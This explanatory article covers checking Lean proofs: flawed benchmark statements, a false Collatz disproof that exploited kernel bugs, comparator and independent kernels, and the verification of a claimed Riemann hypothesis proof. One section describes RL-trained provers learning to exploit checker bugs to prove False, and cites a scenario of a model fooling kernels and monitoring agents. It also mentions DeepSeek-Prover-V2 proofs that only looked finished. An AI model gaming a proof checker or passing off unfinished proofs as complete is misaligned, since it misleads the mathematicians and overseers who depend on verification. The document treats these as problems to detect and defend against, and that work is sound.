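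Contradictory hypotheses are easy to overlook. In an early version of one CombiBench problem, N was supposed to be the smallest period of a sequence, so the Lean statement assumed that no smaller natural number was a period. But 0 is a natural number, and shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it, so 0 always counts as a period and no positive N could satisfy the assumption. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could prove the statement without doing any combinatorics.

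Sometimes the English text itself is wrong. A problem in the benchmark ProverBench gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as

x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x

The values x = 0 and y = 1 satisfy the equation and give u = 1. The left side of the formula is then √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The author had exchanged x and u. Substituting y = u + 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, and the correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. A faithful translation would have copied the mistake, so comparing the Lean with the English would not have revealed it.

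A translation that is true but incomplete has no counterexample. One benchmark problem is to prove an inequality and find the cases in which the two sides are equal, but its Lean version leaves out the second part. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that benchmark errors can raise or lower a system's score, because omissions like this make a problem easier, while a false statement makes it impossible.

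Collections of open problems contain the same kinds of error. Yanahama and Sannai cite a 2025 report by Alexeev, who encountered many wrong statements while formalizing Erdős problems. Some had variables or the ends of a range mixed up, some lacked an assumption that was implicit in the source, and some were worded so freely that they became different problems. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* invite readers to report such errors and submit corrections. A refutation is harder to interpret for these problems because nobody knows whether the original conjecture is true. A prover that disproves the Lean version may have found an error in the translation or settled the conjecture.

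## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture: when the checker is wrong

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI help. The code contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate program for checking Lean proofs. The disproof was still wrong, because it exploited an error in the kernel.

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. According to the conjecture, every starting number eventually reaches 1. Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, notes that extensive testing has never found an exception and that settling the question would cause a sensation (Paulson, 2026, *Why is it all in the kernel?*).

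On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. A proof of `False` makes every other statement provable, including both the Collatz conjecture and its negation. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, published on 1 August 2026, Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura writes that the developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report.

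### Two bugs in one proof

The error concerned inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their elements. Such a type is nested if its definition uses the new type inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. A type's parameter is phantom if the type's elements never use it. According to the official release notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, the kernel's handling of nested types with phantom parameters was incomplete and bypassed the type checker.

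Only a metaprogram, meaning Lean code that builds other Lean code, could exploit this. In ordinary use, Lean's front end catches the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel. De Moura calls the error an implementation bug and says Lean's underlying logic is sound.

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda independently, in the programming language Rust, and it made the check that Lean's kernel skipped. But nanoda had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had already reported the one in nanoda, and the fix came about a week before Gopinathan's report, so only an out-of-date copy of nanoda accepted the proof.

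Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggests that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs. De Moura doesn't report whether Kumar was looking for a bug from the start or the model started looking for one while attempting a real disproof.

### What a Lean user has to trust

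A user has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel that implements it, and any axioms the proof adds. The user also has to trust the build process, which turns source files into stored proofs, and whatever compares the proved theorem with the intended one.

The logic is the least worrying of these. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner on the type theory behind Lean. Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into this type theory, and a version of the type theory into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore lead to a contradiction in the extended set theory.

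How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

The simplest check is the double check mark that appears beside a theorem in the editor once the kernel has accepted its proof. The mark still appears if the proof cites an earlier lemma that contains a `sorry`. An axiom audit reveals the gap, because Lean treats a missing proof as an axiom. For the theorem `swap` from the beginning, the command is:

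```
#print axioms swap
```

For the finished proof, Lean reports that `swap` depends on no axioms. If the proof were missing, Lean would list `sorryAx`. Most larger theorems use some of Lean's three standard axioms. If the list includes `Lean.trustCompiler`, the proof relies on compiled calculations, as two of Aristotle's olympiad proofs did.

In 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced unfinished proofs that looked finished because they used the tactic `apply?`. An axiom audit would have caught them. In a discussion on Lean's chat forum (Rute, Van de Velde and Buzzard, 2025), Buzzard said that Mathlib's automatic checks would have blocked these proofs, because the checks reject tactics that leave messages in the finished code.

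In a similar case in September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits produced a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that earned the double check mark. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces it to a fault in the function Lean uses to cut up text, which the company had found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The kernel was not at fault, and the axiom list showed an extra axiom.

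The next check, lean4checker, reads the stored proofs and runs them through the kernel again. This catches metaprograms that add a theorem without having the kernel check it. But it relies on the stored files being well formed, and it missed the DeepSeek trick. None of these checks protects against an error in the kernel.

Building someone else's proof also means running their code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. He then ran out of memory. He writes on Xena that he would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

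### Comparator and exported proofs

Comparator is the Lean developers' tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. While it was in development, Rute (2025) said he was most worried that long proofs by models trained with reinforcement learning might contain subtle hacks.

The user writes a trusted file called Challenge, which states the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The other party supplies a file called Solution with the same theorem and a complete proof. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describes the main steps:

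1. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox.
2. A second program, lean4export, writes out the resulting definitions and proofs as plain data.
3. Comparator confirms that the theorem is the same in both files, including every definition its statement depends on.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms the user has allowed.
5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user has chosen this option, through nanoda as well.

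Exporting the proof keeps the other party's code out of the final check, because the kernel receives the proof as data and doesn't have to run the program that produced it. Checkers written in other languages can also check an exported proof.

Comparator could not stop the false disproof when it used only Lean's kernel, because the exported proof still contained the faulty definition and the kernel accepted it. With nanoda also switched on, comparator needs only one of the two kernels to be correct. A current copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof, but the old copy accepted it too.

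Comparator also can't evaluate an answer that the other party is free to choose. Suppose the challenge is to prove that the Collatz conjecture is true exactly when A is true, with A left blank. The intended answer is either "true" or "false", but someone could fill in the conjecture itself. The theorem is then only that the conjecture is equivalent to itself, and comparator accepts the proof. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open.

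### More bugs found with AI

People were already using AI to find bugs in proof assistants before July. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 helped find seven in Rocq. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* describes another soundness bug in Lean's kernel, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The fix came out three days before Kumar published his code. Comparator was safe from Hulin's bug because exploiting it required running the malicious program in the same process as the kernel.

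After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search for more bugs with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity. They fixed six programming mistakes within days. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists only one of the six as a soundness bug that could get past comparator. The others either did not affect comparator or were not known to threaten soundness. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all six.

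The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* describes three more ways to prove `False` that Selsam then reported. The first came from a shortcut in the kernel's test of whether two expressions are equal. The test can fail to recognize a true equality, but the kernel stored the equalities it had found and chained them together. If it had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it accepted that a equals c, even when a direct test of a and c would have failed. The result therefore depended on the order of the tests, and a specially constructed input could use this to produce a contradiction.

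The second was a mistake in deciding whether an expression is a proposition. The third was an error in memory management rather than logic. Lean counts the references to each object in memory, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could overflow this counter and corrupt the object.

Nanoda's record on the five bugs that could defeat a check by Lean's kernel alone was good but not perfect:

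| Fix released | Fault in Lean | nanoda's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 July | nested types with phantom parameters | old version fooled through a separate bug, current version safe |
| 10 August | failure to recognize some propositions' types | caught it |
| 21 August | chained equality tests | caught both known exploits |
| 21 August | wrong test for propositions | accepted the false proof |
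| 21 August | overflowing counter | unaffected |

The August update also required a newer version of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic with large numbers, because older versions had bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases. An independent kernel that doesn't use GMP would catch those errors.

### Whether several checkers make error negligible

Suppose each of two checkers misses 1% of bad proofs. If their errors were independent, they would both miss only 0.01%, or one bad proof in 10,000. In general,

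P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, if the first does)

The second factor is 1% only if the errors are independent, but real checkers can share mistakes. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a third kernel, also had the July bug because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel. The official kernel and nanoda shared the bug in the test for propositions, but the developers believe lean4lean did not have it.

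Using two checkers gives limited protection against a program that searches for a bad proof both will accept, even if their errors are independent. If one bad proof in 10,000 gets past both checkers, a program that tries 50,000 independent bad proofs has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. A program written to exploit known bugs can combine one from each checker in a single proof, as Kumar's code did, instead of trying proofs at random.

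A percentage is also a poor description of a soundness bug, because someone writing an ordinary proof would almost never trigger the July bug, while code designed to exploit it would succeed every time. A second checker therefore protects very well against chance errors but less well against a deliberate attack. It still makes an attack harder, since the attacker needs a flaw in each program. De Moura takes the Collatz incident as evidence that independent checking works if users keep every checker up to date.

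Paulson drew the opposite conclusion two days after the fix. He wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. The August bugs partly contradict his claim, since nanoda rejected several false proofs that Lean's kernel accepted. However, these proofs came from people testing the kernel.

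Paulson's other objection is harder to answer. Lean's kernel is complicated, partly because it handles inductive types itself. Isabelle constructs inductive types and recursive functions from more basic principles outside its kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. This approach takes far more work, and Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but it leaves less code to trust.

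### Verified checkers and quick repairs

Another way to make a checker more reliable is to prove it correct. Paulson gives the example of Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. Carneiro is attempting something similar for Lean with lean4lean, which includes a formal description of Lean's type theory and an unfinished proof that the kernel implements it. The proof of the theory's consistency doesn't yet cover inductive types, where the July bug was. According to de Moura, finishing the verification of that part would have exposed the bug. A verified checker still relies on the hardware and on whatever checked the proof of its correctness.

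Some people proposed restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could write such an attack. De Moura rejects this because an attacker can also write the stored proof files directly or alter the computer's memory. In his view, the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, wherever they come from.

Lean's developers have instead added checks to the kernel and are supporting people who build new ones. Their online version of comparator now runs nanoda by default, and they follow its updates daily. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) reports that this version ran six kernel checks by December 2026. All six accepted a proof of a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, because no kernel can check whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning.

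Fixing a bug quickly limits the damage only for people who install the update. Someone also has to check again any proof that an old version accepted. One advantage of keeping complete proofs is that a corrected kernel can recheck them without anyone having to find them again.

### Training a model against a flawed checker

Reinforcement learning makes checker bugs more dangerous. In *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025), a thread on Lean's chat forum, the user GasStationManager pointed out that AlphaProof, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover all learned from rewards that came directly from the proof checker. If the checker has a flaw, a model that explores enough will eventually find it.

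The reward then makes the model use the flaw more often. Suppose a model produces valid proofs for 5% of its training problems and, in one attempt out of a million, finds a way to prove `False`. The checker accepts that attempt, so training makes the same trick more likely on the next problem. Unlike valid methods, the trick works on every problem, including false statements. On problems the model can't solve, only the trick earns a reward, so training on a collection of very hard problems reinforces it most.

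The trainer can detect exploitation of checker bugs by including statements known to be false, because a model with a general exploit will "prove" those too. This test could miss a model that uses the exploit only on hard problems. Running a second checker during training also helps, but if the reward depends on both checkers, training will reward invalid proofs that both accept.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a model that has learned to defeat both Lean's kernel and the agents monitoring it. Such a model could probably deceive many people as well. The post calls this a "scifi scenario", and the DeepSeek trick was much cruder, since printing the axioms was enough to expose it. Even so, Lean's manual, the Lean Language Reference, has added "unaligned AI" to the high-risk cases for which it recommends comparator, and it now recommends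 using external checkers as well. It used to recommend comparator only for cases such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes.

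## The Riemann hypothesis proof: checking 17 million lines of Lean

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's language model, Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than all of Mathlib, rather than a paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct, though nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain all of it.

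The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s with a real part greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The zeta function extends in exactly one way to a differentiable function on all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. The zeros determine how the primes are distributed, and if the hypothesis holds, the number of primes up to x differs from its expected value by only about √x.

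### Who did what

In the note, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he wanted to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right counterpart for the zeta function. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields. It uses polynomials that vanish many times at the same point, a property with no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating this repeated vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts, constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, it suggested a chain of about √X lifts.

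The work ran from 6 October to 16 November. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge acknowledges he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument. Claude also drafted a version in ordinary language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge decided not to publish it. The only account of who did what is Alpöge's own, and the Claude model he used is not publicly available.

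### Is the statement right?

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions on Xena that people should ask about AI-written Lean code. Is the formal statement right? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid? The Lean and Mathlib communities' certification, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers them in that order.

Alpöge did not have to write the statement, because Mathlib already contained it. Apart from the order and notation of the conditions, Mathlib's definition is:

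```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) →
    riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The statement is about any complex number s where the zeta function is zero. The condition involving n excludes the trivial zeros. Since Lean's natural numbers start at 0, −2 * (n + 1) runs through −2, −4, −6 and so on. Without this condition, s = −2 would be a counterexample. The conclusion is that the real part of s is 1/2. Lean treats 1/2 as a fraction here because the real part is a real number.

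The condition s ≠ 1 looks unnecessary, because the zeta function has no value at 1. But every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has one at 1 too. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who developed this part of Mathlib, tell the story in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Their construction subtracts 1/(1 − s), which at s = 1 becomes 1/0, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0. Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis did not exclude s = 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the value there happened to be 0, the statement would be false for a trivial reason. The value turned out to be

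(γ − log 4π)/2 ≈ −0.977

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The condition is therefore harmless, and the statement is equivalent with or without it.

Mathlib's version correctly excludes only the negative even numbers and 1; excluding too many zeros would have been more dangerous.

The statement also depends on the definition of `riemannZeta`, but two properties are enough to identify the function: it equals the series wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Mathlib has proofs of both, along with other classical results such as ζ(2) = π²/6. Experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed the definition long before the proof existed. It is therefore much easier to trust than the definitions used for the classification of finite simple groups, most of which came from an AI-written library.

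### The generalized version

Alpöge's code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions give each term of the zeta series a weight that depends on the remainder when n is divided by a fixed number N. With N = 4, one choice of weights gives

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

The zeros of these functions control how the primes are distributed among the possible remainders. The zeta function is the case where every weight is 1, so a proof for it alone does not settle the others.

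Here the release uses its own statements, which readers had to check separately. There are three, and this is one of them, with its parts in a different order:

```
def DirichletLZerosOnLine : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (N : ℕ) [NeZero N] (χ : DirichletCharacter ℂ N),
    DirichletCharacter.LFunction χ s = 0 →
    0 < s.re → s.re < 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The statement covers every N other than 0 and every valid choice of weights χ, but only zeros with a real part strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that examines the statements clause by clause, shows why the first inequality has to be strict. Take N = 2, with weight 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. Removing the even terms from the zeta series gives

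L(s) = (1 − 1/2ˢ) · ζ(s)

This is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, for example at s = 2πi/log 2, which is about 9.06i. That number has real part 0, so replacing < with ≤ would make the statement false.

The certification of 21 November mentions only the Riemann hypothesis, and Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that this had not changed by 26 November. The machine checks covered the generalized theorems as well, so the difference is in who has vouched for the wording of the statements. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who ran his own checks, has also published an explanation of why the statements have the intended meaning. Mathematicians sometimes use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for much broader families of functions, which this proof does not cover.

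### Does the code compile?

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Anthropic's Claude Code to run the checks and posted the logs in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 modules (Lean files) compiled without errors on the day of the release. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled them and obtained the same exported proof. One of these builds ran in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine.

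Few mathematicians own a computer that can comfortably compile the original proof. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that compiling it took about 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. Anthropic's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had raised the same problem. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company announced in September that Claude had turned the known 129-page proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Buzzard could compile it only on a large machine that Anthropic lent him.

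The two projects are of similar size. The Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem confirmed a proof that number theorists had studied for three decades and already understood, whereas the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis came before people understood the argument.

Code on this scale can still be useful to others. A month after the Fermat announcement, *An asymptotic Jensen-Polya criterion for GRH* (2026) reused a proof from Anthropic's code as part of its formal construction of Dedekind zeta functions, which are versions of the zeta function for other number systems.

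### Does it prove that statement?

The name `RiemannHypothesis` in someone else's code may not refer to the actual Riemann hypothesis, because the code could define the name or its symbols differently. Sutherland first confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. Members of the community then wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without a proof. Comparator, the tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources, confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Another program, con-leche, independently confirmed this and also matched the other four theorems.

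The axiom audit listed only Lean's three standard axioms for all five theorems, and Sutherland found no axioms declared outside Lean's core. The whole claim therefore depends on very little text. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two files contain all the statements and the other 175,185 files are used only to prove them.

### Is the proof valid?

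The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 when compressed. These were Sutherland's results late on the day of the release:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean's kernel | every module in turn | accepted all 175,187 |
| lean4lean | every module in turn | accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | the whole export | accepted, 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest version | the whole export | accepted, 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
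| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | the whole export | declined |
| Lean's kernel, two settings | the whole export | still running |
| comparator | statements, axioms and proof | first two passed, proof still running |

"Declined" means that a checker stopped without a verdict, not that it found a mistake. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined because they don't support one kind of type that appears in the proof. Lean4lean initially did not finish checking five modules because their calculations exceeded its step limit, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Lean's own kernel was slow on the export because it uses only one thread.

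Con-leche and con-ron each come with a formal proof that the checker can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. This guards against the kind of programming mistakes that let false proofs through in July and August. Nanoda has no such proof, and the one for lean4lean was unfinished in August.

Maier notes that some of Alpöge's code uses tactics that skip the usual checks in Lean's front end. This leaves the kernel as the only safeguard, which was a particular reason to want several kernels. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had also avoided those checks. However, Alpöge's proof uses Lean 4.33.1, the August release that fixed the last of the bugs found that summer.

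By 21 November, con-ron had also accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his compilation, axiom audit, kernel replay and nanoda run all finished without errors that day. Volunteers also ran checkers written in C# and Java, and both accepted the proof.

The reports disagree about whether Lean's official kernel had checked the whole export. The certification lists it among the programs that had, but Maier writes that those runs had no verdict on the morning of 22 November. Buzzard was still waiting for comparator to finish. The delay hardly weakens the case for the proof, because Lean's kernel had already accepted every module separately and other kernels had accepted the whole export. Maier quotes Sutherland's comment to Scientific American that the probability of anything fishy was "approximately zero".

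Repeating the checks is easier than compiling the code, because the export is plain data. Sutherland estimates that comparator needs about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space, while con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and less than four minutes on 64 threads.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers soon tried to shrink the proof. They found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code. The rest developed the tools that argument needed, many of which were established theories missing from Mathlib. Deleting everything the main theorems didn't use would have removed at most about 8% of the code, so a much shorter proof would require a rewrite. The trimmed version also never compiled.

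On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published one written with Claude. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein compiled all 794 modules of the compact edition and found only the three standard axioms. Comparator then ran for five hours, confirmed the five statements and reported that all six of its kernel checks had accepted the proof, including the two settings of Lean's kernel that had been so slow on the original. Rubinstein ran comparator without its sandbox, which Rubinstein's computers don't allow, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox.

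| Proof | Lines of Lean | Machine and time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | compiled on 96 cores with 500 GB of memory |
| Riemann hypothesis, original | about 17 million | about 21 hours to compile on a large cloud machine |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact | about 76,000 | one to two hours to compile on 12 cores with 24 GB |

The compilation time for the compact edition assumes that the user already has a compiled copy of Mathlib.

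The two Riemann proofs state their theorems in the same words but use different versions of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland's caution that nobody has formally checked that the two versions of the definitions are equivalent. He found that the top-level definitions are unchanged and that only some of the definitions beneath them differ. Experts maintain both versions, so a real difference in meaning is unlikely.

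The shorter proof makes an accidental exploit of a checker bug even less likely, since the exploit would have to survive a thorough rewrite. It is also short enough for a determined reader to work through. Jay roughly estimates that its 76,000 lines would correspond to about 1,300 pages, based on the original's ratio of code to text.

### A verified proof that nobody can explain

Mathematicians can already use the theorem. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates points out that hundreds of published results begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the proof confirms them all. Checking a major proof usually takes months, and this one took a day. One consequence is already in Lean. Volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalization to prove Robin's inequality, which says that for every n above 5,040 the sum of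 the divisors of n is less than

e^γ · n · log log n

They didn't need to understand the proof of the hypothesis to do this.

But almost all mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so they had hoped for more than confirmation. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two fields. Williams writes that the proof is too long, too broad and too rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains either. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, said that the 250,000 pages surprised him more than the claim did. The original code also has almost no comments to help a reader.

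Taylor drew a similar distinction the day after the release, writing about formalization in general. He uses automatic formalization to check quickly that a theorem is correct, but thinks people gain perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem by formalizing it themselves to Mathlib's standard.

Efforts to explain the proof began at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and summarizes it in three steps:

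1. For every small ε > 0, the proof constructs weighted sums over primes that, after subtracting their expected values, stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε). This holds for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y.
2. A zero with a real part greater than 1/2 would create a pole (a point where a function becomes infinite) in an integral transform of such a sum. The bound rules this out.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that exchanges s and 1 − s. A zero with a real part of 1/3 would therefore imply another with a real part of 2/3, which step 2 excludes. Every nontrivial zero must have a real part of exactly 1/2.

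Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses the chains of theta lifts. The second and third steps are much closer to familiar methods, and Lean has checked them separately, assuming the bound.

Rubinstein's 265-page draft, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, tries to present the argument in the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, again an upper bound for a sum over prime powers, and some estimates it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Lean has verified the whole argument, but a reader of the draft still has to take the central part on trust.

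Alpöge expects great simplifications to the proof and plans to write it up properly and give talks on it. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a separate manuscript of more than 900 pages without AI. It might offer another route, but he says it is far from ready. In early December, mathematicians were still trying to make sense of Alpöge's proof, according to *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".
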